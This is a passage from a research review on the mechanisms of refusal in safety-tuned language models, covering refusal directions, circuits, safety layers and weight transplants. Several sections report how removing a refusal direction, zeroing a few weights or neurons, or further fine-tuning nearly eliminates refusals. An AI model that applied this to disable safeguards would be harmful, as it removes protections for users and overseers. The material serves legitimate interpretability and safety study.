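Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the usual difference between the gains of the preferred and rejected replies. The terms $\tilde{s}^{+}$ and $\tilde{s}^{-}$ measure how strongly the activations for each reply point along a refusal direction, and $\lambda$ sets how much this measurement counts. These scores were computed once, before DPO began, and kept fixed, so they change how much each pair of replies influences training, but the only quantity that varies with the model's weights is still $\Delta_\theta$, which comes from output probabilities. Obtaining the scores also required looking inside the model. Training that restricts which parts of the network may change is a more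 serious exception.

### Different circuits behind the same behaviour

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed two small networks that compute the same output in different ways. In one, four units all feed into each other, while the other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. For any input, the two networks have the same output probabilities after two steps, so no number of tests that set the input and read this output can tell them apart. When the experimenters also recorded one internal unit, they needed about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network.

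They also prove a lower bound on the number of trials needed to reach such a conclusion. Let $D$ be the average evidence that one trial gives against the closest rival explanation, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $D$ is 0, no amount of data is enough. Otherwise, an experimenter who accepts an error rate of $\alpha$ needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D$ trials on average.

In the two-signal example, networks with settings (6, 0) and (0, 6) refuse every training prompt with the same probability, so $D=0$. If an experimenter sets $h_2$ to 0 on a harmful prompt, the (6, 0) network still refuses with probability 0.98, but the (0, 6) network refuses with probability 0.12. Then $D \approx 2.0$, so telling the networks apart with a 5% error rate takes at least about 1.5 trials on average.

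Ordinary training can produce networks that are equally accurate but carry the answer in different numbers of units. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, with six hidden units each, to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then patched every possible set of units in each network to find the smallest set that carried the answer at least nine times in ten. This set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

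The differences were smaller in language models. Five models with the GPT-2 small design shared one training recipe and differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. All were at least 98.9% accurate at completing a sentence with the right name. With a success threshold of 90%, two attention heads were enough in every model, but with a threshold of 95%, some models needed two and others three. The size of a circuit can therefore depend on the threshold as well as on the network. In one model, the circuit went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training.

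Instruction-tuned models gave a similar result for country capitals. Three models from one family were each at least 99.9% accurate, but the circuit needed two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both the smaller and the larger model.

None of these tasks is refusal, but in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) found redundant refusal features that stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. If such a feature is also dormant on the training prompts, the loss is the same with or without it.

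### Three training objectives compared

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, carried out the most direct comparison for refusal. They started from three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and trained each one in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT), in which the target replies also contained reasoning about whether the request was safe.
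- Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation of a preferred reply with a term that raises its odds relative to a rejected one.

They then measured noising effects on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, using the model's preference for a refusal token over a compliance token as the score. Components with a positive effect promote refusal. Those with a negative effect suppress it, so removing them would make the model more likely to refuse.

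They first patched whole layers, then looked for individual MLP blocks and attention heads in the five layers with the largest effects. For each model, the table gives the component with the largest effect and two measures of behaviour: unsafe answers to adversarially worded harmful prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Leading component | Effect |
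|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | head 25, layer 30 | −0.33 |
| Llama, Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 42.8% | MLP block, layer 31 | +0.90 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | MLP block, layer 29 | spread over several MLP blocks |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 36.0% | MLP block, layer 40 | +0.24 to +0.47 for all components |
| Gemma, Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 0.8% | MLP block, layer 39 | −0.44 |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | MLP block, layer 38 | +0.24 to +0.47 for all components |
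| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 62.4% | MLP block, layer 32 | positive |
| Qwen, Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 24.0% | MLP block, layer 31 | −0.36 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | MLP block, layer 32 | +0.48 |

The refusal rate on harmful prompts was a poor guide to which components affected refusal most. Llama models trained with SFT and Ra-SFT gave nearly the same share of unsafe answers, but the leading component was an attention head that suppresses refusal in one model and an MLP block that strongly promotes it in the other. The two Qwen models also had nearly equal rates, and their leading components again had opposite effects. The models did differ on harmless prompts, so broader behavioural tests would have told them apart, but would not have shown which components were responsible.

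Knowing the training objective was also not enough to locate refusal. Supervised fine-tuning produced a leading attention head in Llama, a nearly even spread across components in Gemma, and a leading MLP block in Qwen.

The objective still made a difference. Head 25 in Llama suppressed refusal after all three kinds of training, but its effect was weaker after Ra-SFT (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15) than after SFT (−0.33). In all three base models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after Ra-SFT. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning data produces a distinct kind of refusal computation.

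Some of that difference may come from the format of the replies. After Ra-SFT, Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the experimenters had to remove it to identify refusals. The training data were also matched but not identical, because ORPO needs pairs of replies and used 11,179 prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They left out online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new training replies as it learns, because the data would then have differed between methods. Many developers use online reinforcement learning, so the results may not apply to their models. The researchers also deliberately excluded the early layers from their search for components, so they would have missed any attention head there that detects harm.

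The exact rankings are also somewhat uncertain. When the experimenters resampled the prompt pairs, the order of components was fairly stable in Qwen but much less stable in Gemma after SFT and ORPO, where many components had similar effects. Across two runs of the same Gemma model under matched conditions, responses to 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched between refusal and compliance.

The comparison of objectives also used one fixed random seed for training, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Seeds can affect even a model's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, though part of that range came from randomness in generating the replies. Repeating the comparison with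 several seeds would show how much of the variation in components is due to the objective.

### Gradient descent favours some solutions

Training can favor some solutions over others even when their losses are equal. In the two-signal example, the loss on a harmful prompt depends only on $a+b$, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step. If training starts at (0, 0) and stops when the sum reaches 6, it always ends at (3, 3). It could end at (6, 0) only if $a$ started 6 higher than $b$.

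There is also a general theory of such preferences. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, which describes how Bayesian inference chooses between solutions in a neural network. After $n$ training samples, the log-odds in favour of a simple solution $u$ over a complex solution $v$ are approximately

$$n\,[\ell(v) - \ell(u)] + [\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)]\log n$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of a solution and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Simple solutions have a low $\lambda$ and lie in broad basins, where many small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Suppose $u$ has a loss 0.01 higher than $v$ but a $\lambda$ that is 10 lower. With 1,000 samples, the log-odds are about $-10 + 69 = 59$, so the simple solution wins despite its worse fit. With 10,000 samples they are about $-100 + 92 = -8$, and the complex solution wins. When the losses are equal, the first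 term disappears and the simpler solution is always favoured.

This is a good reason to reject a stronger version of the argument, which says that training picks at random from all the solutions that fit. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some experimental support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, which also makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, using different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on those questions at a similar or lower training loss. But this test measured only behaviour, and they note that the runs may have reached different solutions with the same problem.

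It is hard to predict which solution training will reach. In the example, it depends on the base model, even though the safety data and the loss are identical. If $a$ starts at 4 and $b$ at 0, training ends at (5, 1), and the model refuses a new harmful prompt in mild wording. If the starting values are reversed, training ends at (1, 5), and the model answers the same prompt.

The starting point also matters in real models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave many small base models the same safety training. The pattern of prompts each model failed to refuse correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20–50% of the variation in a model's safety scores across questions after harmful fine-tuning, but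 they needed activations recorded before the fine-tuning to do so.

Singular learning theory is similarly limited as a guide to where refusal is located. It concerns Bayesian inference, and gradient descent does not always find the solutions that Bayesian inference favours. Using it to compare two refusal mechanisms also requires knowing what those mechanisms are and estimating how complex each one is in the actual network.

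### Similar structures recur across models

If most models ended up with the same refusal mechanism, the many alternatives that fit the data would matter less. There is some evidence for this. He and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with at most 200 test prompts each. The models refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, but each depended on a single direction in its activations. Removing that direction reduced refusals to 1.4% or less in every model.

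Nguyen and colleagues also found that patching whole layers had its largest effect late in the network in all nine of their models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method itself produces large effects in late layers. Replacing the entire residual stream just before the output changes the answer completely in any transformer.

Even within one model, the refusal signal can peak at different layers for different languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) used layer 30 to find the refusal directions for English and Belarusian, which were closely aligned there. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one. The signal peaked around layers 35–40 for Bashkir and around layers 20–25 for Tajik.

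If studies found a refusal direction in enough models, researchers could reasonably expect a new model to have one before they examine it. They would be relying on earlier studies of activations, not on the loss function, just as a doctor expects a patient's heart to be in the chest because anatomists have looked inside many other people. Researchers still would not know which heads and MLP blocks write to the direction, and these varied in the comparison of training objectives.

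### The weight change as a record

Anyone with both models can subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get a complete record of what training changed. This objection is stronger than the others because the record exists for every model and doesn't require guessing what training favours. But weights are internal to the model, so reading the record already means looking inside it.

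The weight changes from fine-tuning are also "not generally interpretable" as they stand, according to Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They trained an adapter, an additional component that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words. The descriptions were accurate in two early tests, one on hidden behaviours and the other on newly learned facts. However, a description of what a model has learned does not identify which components produce a refusal.

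Even a readable record of training shows only how the weights changed. If training moves the example network's weights on meaning and wording from (4, 0) to (5, 1), the finished network gives meaning five times as much weight as wording. The record shows only that both weights increased by 1, which might suggest that refusal depends equally on the two.

### Whether looking inside settles the matter

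The argument against relying on the loss also applies in part to internal evidence. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can match the internal states of the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of its activation space. An intervention rules out some explanations but may leave others. For example, setting $h_2$ to 0 on a harmful prompt distinguishes a network that relies on meaning from one that relies on wording, but it does not show whether the signal for meaning comes from one attention head or two. Determining that would require intervening on the heads.

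## What fine-tuning changes in a model that could already recognise harm

The result of safety fine-tuning depends on what the base model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning might build a refusal mechanism from new parts. Or the base model might already be able to recognise harmful requests and word a refusal, so that fine-tuning only has to connect these abilities. In the second case, fine-tuning would change only C in the example with components A, B and C.

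If fine-tuning mostly adds a connection between harm recognition and refusal, a probe should detect harm in the base model, and the directions and neurons that respond to harm there should still affect refusal in the aligned model. If it builds a new mechanism, those directions and neurons should have little effect on refusal, and the aligned model should have features that its base model lacks.

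### Detecting harm in base models

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, looked for signs of harm in the activations of five families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained two kinds of simple classifier on every layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. Before the first layer, where the vector holds only the last token, accuracy was close to chance. It approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models gave about the same results as aligned ones.

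The classifiers may have learned something simpler than harm, such as writing style. The harmful prompts came from published collections such as AdvBench, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones, so the two sets probably differed in style as well as content.

Zhou and colleagues then examined the middle layers by applying the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores. In Llama-2 7B Chat, layers 16 to 24 produced positive words for harmless prompts and negative words for harmful ones, and later layers produced the opening words of the reply. The base model's middle layers produced words such as "answer" for both kinds of prompt. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, and that alignment links these concepts to negative words and then to refusal.

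This part of the evidence is weaker. The base model's prompts ended in a line break instead of the full chat template, so the model may not have been about to write a reply. Zhou and colleagues also measured how consistent the middle-layer words were across harmful prompts. Across seven aligned models, greater consistency correlated with fewer harmful answers (−0.516), but with so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

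### Small changes to the weights

Another early study showed how training can change behaviour while leaving the responsible components almost untouched. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT2-medium, an older base model with 24 layers, write less toxic text. They described each MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

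The vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ is active, and $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The function $\sigma$ is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to values near zero. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and selected the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ were closest in direction to the probe. Several of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one neuron's $v_i$ from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

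DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic neurons. Their weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. DPO instead changed the residual stream that reached them. For example, if $k_i \cdot x$ is 2 before training, the neuron's activation is about 1.95. If earlier layers add an offset after training that lowers $k_i \cdot x$ by 3, to −1, the activation becomes about −0.16 and the neuron adds almost nothing, although $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the same as before.

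The offset came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier MLP blocks. Most of these neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, so their GELU activations were slightly negative. Training had moved their $v_i$ in the opposite direction to the offset, and multiplying by the negative activations reversed the sign. Making seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate raised the toxicity score to 0.458, so these neurons could still promote toxic output.

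Anyone who searched this model for the largest weight changes would have missed the toxic neurons. But the experiment did not test refusal, because the training taught GPT2-medium to continue sentences politely rather than to decline requests. Lee and colleagues suspected that the changes were small and widespread because DPO discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. They contrasted their finding with an earlier study of fine-tuning on artificial tasks, which had found the changes concentrated in late layers.

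In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to refusal, using an artificial language. Each input combined tokens for a task and for the material to perform it on, and only the combination determined whether the input was unsafe. In English, "design a bomb" would be unsafe, while "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" would be safe. They first taught a small transformer to carry out the tasks. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or a method that also penalises unwanted replies to train it to answer unsafe inputs with a "null" token, which stood for refusal.

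They examined $\Delta W$, the change that safety training made to the first weight matrix of an MLP block. In the simplest case, such a change detects one direction $v$ in its input $h$ and writes one direction $u$:

$$\Delta W\, h = (v \cdot h)\, u$$

If $v \cdot h$ is 0 for safe inputs and 1 for unsafe ones, the change adds $u$ for unsafe inputs and nothing for safe ones. The real changes had several such pairs of directions but worked in much the same way. They had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones, and what they added was nearly perpendicular to anything the old weights could produce. As a result, the activations split into a safe cluster and an unsafe cluster. A single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones.

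To test whether $\Delta W$ caused the split, Jain and colleagues added back different amounts of it. The clusters moved further apart as they added more, up to the full change. Adding more than the full change made models trained with supervised fine-tuning, the weakest method, more robust without harming performance on safe inputs.

Jain and colleagues found similar clusters and weight changes when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. However, the chat versions had also learned to follow ordinary instructions, so safety training cannot explain all of the difference. The artificial language is also limited because its distinction between safe and unsafe inputs appeared only in safety training, whereas a real base model has already been trained on a great deal of text about bombs and crime. The experiment shows how a small change can produce refusal, but not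 whether a real model would reuse what it learned in pretraining.

### Moving refusal directions between models

A more direct test is to take a refusal direction from one model and apply it to another. A refusal direction is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Kissane and colleagues (2024) ran this test in their work on base models that refuse, and Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built on that work in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*.

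Kissane and colleagues added the aligned model's refusal direction to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, which raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Removing the direction almost eliminated the refusals the base models gave on their own. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, behaved differently. Removing a refusal direction hardly changed how often the base model refused. Vicuna, its aligned version, stopped refusing after its own direction was removed, but not after the base model's direction was removed. Adding the base model's direction often produced a different kind of refusal, in which the model claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. The difference may come from the lack of chatbot text in pretraining, or LLaMA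 1 may be a less capable model.

Du and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B in three versions: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's Instruct model. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of prompts each version refused.

| Prompts and intervention | Base | Supervised | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
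| Harmful, own direction removed | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Harmful, base direction removed | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Harmless, no intervention | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Harmless, own direction added | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless, base direction added | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The Instruct model depended almost entirely on its own refusal direction and hardly at all on the base model's. The two directions also had low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction, and that directions transfer from aligned to base models but not well from base to aligned models.

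The supervised model is an exception. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, more than the base model refused after the same intervention. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model prone to refuse, and that the DPO stage in the Instruct model's training reduced this tendency. But the supervised model came from a separate project, Tulu 3, with its own training data, and was not an earlier stage of the Instruct model, so the comparison cannot show what DPO did. The supervised model still refused 79% of harmful prompts without its own direction, so it must have had other ways to produce refusals.

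Truthfulness carried over from the base model to the Instruct model much better than refusal did. Du and colleagues found a direction that separates true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in China". They added or subtracted this direction to reverse the model's judgement, and scored each intervention by the fraction of the largest possible change in probability that it achieved. On statements about cities, the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.88 and the base model's scored 0.90. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on all six sets of statements. Fine-tuning also barely changed where the model stored facts. It therefore does not replace every direction in a model, and the change in the refusal direction needs its own explanation.

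Some of that change may come from the prompts. The truthfulness tests gave all the models the same examples and wording. In the refusal tests, the aligned Llama models used their official chat templates, while the base model used a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B could use the aligned model's template, and removing the base model's direction cut the aligned model's refusals from 0.85 to 0.13, nearly as far as removing the aligned model's own direction did (0.04). For Gemma 2 9B, whose base version needed a slightly different template, removing the base model's direction only lowered refusals from 0.98 to 0.87. This only hints that the template matters, because the comparison covers just three model families.

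How often the base model refuses may also matter. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 21% of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning, so the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts may mostly reflect what the prompts were about. That direction could identify harmful prompts well and still have little to do with refusal.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tracks the refusal direction through the published training stages of OLMo 2 1B. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and removing its direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and removing the direction had a clear effect, which was larger still at later stages. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the direction stayed close to its final orientation. The stages differed in both data and objective, so comparing them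 does not identify which part of the training produced the direction.

Labunets also proposed an explanation based on how refusals begin. For a refusal that opens with token $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation $h$ is

$$\nabla_h\big[-\log p(r)\big] = -w_r + \sum_k p_k\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the vector that the final matrix uses to score token $k$, and $p_k$ is that token's probability. Training moves against the gradient and so pushes $h$ towards $w_r$. If most refusals open with "I", training pushes the activations for very different harmful prompts in much the same direction.

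In the finished OLMo model, small training steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards random English words moved them the opposite way. This fits the idea that training on refusals creates the direction. But it is not a strong test, because the direction already controlled refusal in that model, so any step that makes refusal more likely would tend to move activations along it.

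### Features and neurons in the aligned model

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) searches for features that exist only after fine-tuning. It compares the base and aligned versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a network that breaks down the activations of both models into a shared set of features. Each feature has a direction for each model. If the base model's direction has a length close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the aligned model.

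An earlier form of the method gave many false results. Its training penalised the length of the directions, so it could shrink a base direction to zero even when the base model had the feature. It could also represent one concept with different features in the two models. Minder and colleagues trained without this penalty and still found features specific to the aligned model, several of them related to refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, and another to unethical content based on stereotypes.

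Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 crosscoder features that seemed most specific to the aligned model and split them into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half to the base model's activations at a middle layer and passed the result through the rest of the aligned model. Over the early tokens of the reply, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap to the aligned model's output probabilities, and the other half closed 6%. The test covered ordinary conversations, so it does not measure refusal separately. They also acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations, so the method cannot show whether fine-tuning created a new mechanism or a new connection to an existing one.

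*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) compares individual MLP neurons in eight pairs of base and aligned models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. It uses contrastive neuron attribution to select the 0.1% of neurons whose average activation differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, then sets these neurons to zero.

In the aligned models, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 78–93% to 2–58%, dropping by more than half in six of the eight models. The base models had neurons with similar differences in activation, but changing them mostly altered the content of the reply. For example, in response to a question about how to pick a lock, doubling the neurons' activations made an aligned Llama model refuse more firmly, while its base model only gave a different sort of answer. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning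 turns an existing structure into a "refusal gate".

The contrast is less clear than this suggests, because five of the eight base models refused about 12% of the requests or fewer to begin with, which left little room for a drop. The refusal rate of Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that refused most, fell from 35% to 21%, so some base models may have a weak form of the same gate.

The neurons also changed a good deal. For two models, Herring and colleagues compared the 200 neurons with the largest differences in the base version with the 200 in the aligned version. In Llama-3.2-1B, 82% of the base model's neurons and 87% of the aligned model's were in the last three layers, but only 17 neurons were in both sets. In Qwen2.5-3B, 28 were. The last three layers of the Llama model contain more than 24,000 neurons, so chance alone would give an overlap of about one. This suggests that some of the base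 model's structure survived.

The concentration in late layers and the low overlap are not specific to refusal. Neurons selected in the same way for questions about capital cities and for grammatical agreement were also mostly in late layers, and between 12% and 29% of them were the same before and after fine-tuning. Herring and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so it is unclear how much of the refusal mechanism the neurons selected for refusal make up.

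### New mechanism or new connection?

The base models that already refuse are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning creates an entirely new mechanism. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the direction taken from the aligned model could cause or prevent refusals in the base model. This could only work if the base model's later layers already turned activity along that direction into a refusal. A new mechanism also wouldn't explain why the direction from Qwen's base model still had such a large effect after fine-tuning.

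The Llama-3.1-8B results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning adds a new connection. If the Instruct model used the base model's signal for harm, removing that signal should have lowered refusals by much more than three percentage points. The low overlap between neurons is also surprising if fine-tuning only joined existing parts. A defender could answer that the base direction captures just one of several signals for harm, and that the aligned model can rely on the others, much as the example network still refuses when it loses A but keeps B. But in models that already refuse about half of harmful requests before fine-tuning, the connection already exists, and fine-tuning would only strengthen it.

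A mixture of the two explains more of the results than either does alone. Pretraining would supply much of the information about harm and the later layers that can word a refusal. Fine-tuning would then build or strengthen the steps in between, and change which neurons and directions carry the signal. The weight changes in the artificial language have this form, because they respond to a difference between inputs and write the result in a new direction. The mixture would also explain why refusal directions transfer more easily from aligned models to base models than from base models to aligned ones. The aligned direction acts on later layers that both models share, while the base direction may mark harmful content without causing a refusal.

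Fine-tuning probably has to build more in some base models than in others. Qwen 1.5 0.5B seems to have needed little more than strengthening what was already there, while LLaMA 1 7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed more. Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data are one possible reason for the difference. Developers could test this by pretraining the same model with and without such transcripts, giving both versions identical safety fine-tuning, and checking whether each base model's refusal direction still works afterwards.

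## Whether safety sits in particular layers or weights

If fine-tuning builds or strengthens the steps between recognising harm and wording a refusal, those steps might occur in a few neighbouring layers or depend on a small share of the weights scattered across the network. Early studies reported evidence for both possibilities. Later experiments moved weights between models or compared the directions in which training changes them, and their results are harder to reconcile with either possibility.

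### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, argued that safety sits in particular layers. They ran pairs of questions, either two normal ones or a normal and a malicious one, through four aligned models. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two questions' vectors at the last position. Baek explains in seminar slides on the paper that a clear gap between the two kinds of pair appeared in the middle layers. Li and colleagues did not find this gap in the base models and concluded that alignment produces it. They could not check this for Phi-3 mini, whose developers have not released a base version.

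They then used over-refusal to find the edges of the region. They multiplied the weights in a run of layers by a factor above 1 and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. They widened the run one layer at a time, expecting over-refusal to rise with each safety layer they added and to fall once they added unrelated layers, which would dilute the effect. Baek lists the final ranges as layers 6–12 in Llama-3 8B Instruct, 6–14 in Llama-2 7B Chat, 6–11 in Gemma 2B and 11–15 in Phi-3 mini.

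The edges are reliable only if the assumption about dilution is correct. Scaling up many layers at once may also damage a model, which could make it refuse less for reasons unrelated to safety. Over-refusal is an indirect measure. In the earlier example with two signals, it would point to the layers that respond to alarming wording, which may not be the layers that respond to harmful meaning.

In a last test, Li and colleagues trained the models further on new tasks while keeping the safety layers fixed. These models gave far fewer harmful answers than models in which every weight could change, and did about as well on the new tasks. This suggests the layers matter, but freezing any part of a model limits how far it can change. The result therefore supports this particular location only to the extent that freezing the same number of other layers works less well. Baek also points out that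 the study covered few models and used a private dataset of only 721 items.

### Sparse safety-critical weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked instead for individual weights in Llama-2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They point out that to refuse a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and compose a polite reply. Much of that is ordinary language ability, so they searched for weights that contribute to refusal and to little else.

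One study estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful prompts and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. It then selected the weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary instructions. Setting fewer than 3% of the model's weights to zero ended nearly all refusals, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. The study repeated the search with ranks, which are simple components that add up to a weight matrix. Each rank responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. Fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, were safety-critical.

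The 3% excludes everything that ordinary tasks also use, so it is not the full share of the model that refusal uses. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without excluding the shared ones, refusal disappeared and ordinary accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing only the one rank that mattered most for safety lowered ordinary accuracy to 0.38. The weights that refusal depends on most therefore seem to be ones the model needs to write anything sensible.

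The 3% figure also does not show which layers safety depends on. Wei and colleagues ranked the weights separately within each row of each matrix, so every layer started with the same share of candidates. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 3% is about 200 million weights. The method spreads them through the network by design, so their sparsity does not show that the mechanism is in any particular place.

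They did find a difference between kinds of component. For each matrix, they took the top 5% of weights for safety, $A$, and the top 5% for ordinary tasks, $B$, and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the safety set and the ordinary-ability set each have 100 weights and share 50, the overlap index is 50/150, or 0.33. The index was lower in the MLP blocks than in attention, so safety and ordinary ability were easier to tell apart in the MLP blocks. This doesn't show that the MLP blocks matter more to refusal, because attention could matter just as much while sharing more of its weights with other tasks.

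The study also gives an example of a misleading probe. In the 7B model, probes on more than half of the 1,024 attention heads could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads reduced refusal less than removing the weights identified by the subtraction method, for the same loss of ordinary ability.

Wei and colleagues tested their location by freezing it during further training, as Li and colleagues had, but got a less encouraging result. They trained the 7B model on ordinary instructions, which can erode refusal by accident. After 10 examples, the model complied with 53% of harmful prompts if all its weights could change, and with 23% if the 67% most important for safety were frozen. After 100 examples, the figures were 94% and 89%. The researchers suspect that the training created new pathways around the frozen weights. If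 so, ablation had correctly identified weights that the finished model needed for refusal, but further training could still change the model's behaviour without changing those weights.

### Moving weights between twins

Zong and colleagues copied weights from an aligned model into an unaligned model with the same architecture and counted how many refusals resulted. This is denoising with weights in place of activations, so it tests whether the copied weights are sufficient for refusal, whereas removing weights from a model that refuses tests whether they are necessary.

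Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the aligned model is RealSafe-R1-7B, which has 28 layers and learned to refuse from about 15,000 examples. Its counterpart, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model without that safety training. In the Llama pair, the aligned model is saferlhf_ultra_sft, which has 32 layers and which they describe as a fine-tuned version of the Instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B. Its counterpart is Llama-3.1-8B. If that counterpart is the plain base model, the transplanted weights reflect ordinary instruction training as well as safety training.

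Each test used only harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the twin answered. A similar filter for harmless prompts selected cases where the aligned model refused by mistake. The main experiments used three sets of at most 30 harmful prompts, from the benchmarks TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench.

The first experiments replaced whole classes of weights. In the Qwen pair, replacing every MLP block gave 19, 17 and 27 refusals on the three sets, and replacing all the attention weights gave 5, 2 and 10. In the Llama pair, replacing the MLP blocks gave 21, 4 and 17 refusals, and replacing the attention weights gave 5, 0 and 0.

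Next, they divided the MLP blocks into groups of four layers and transplanted one group at a time. In the Qwen pair, layers 8–11 produced the most refusals on TwinPrompt (7) and AdvBench (10), and tied with four other groups at 3 on SGXSTest. In the Llama pair, every group had little effect. Layers 8–11 produced 2 refusals on TwinPrompt, none on SGXSTest and 1 on AdvBench, and the other seven groups together produced 1 refusal across all three sets.

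The third step was a greedy search that started from the unaligned twin and added the group of MLP blocks that produced the most refusals, then repeated this with the remaining groups until all were in place. Ties went to the group that produced more safe answers of other kinds. Layers 8–11 were added first in all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark. The tie-break decided that first choice in two searches, both on SGXSTest. In one of these, on the Llama pair, adding layers 8–11 produced no refusals.

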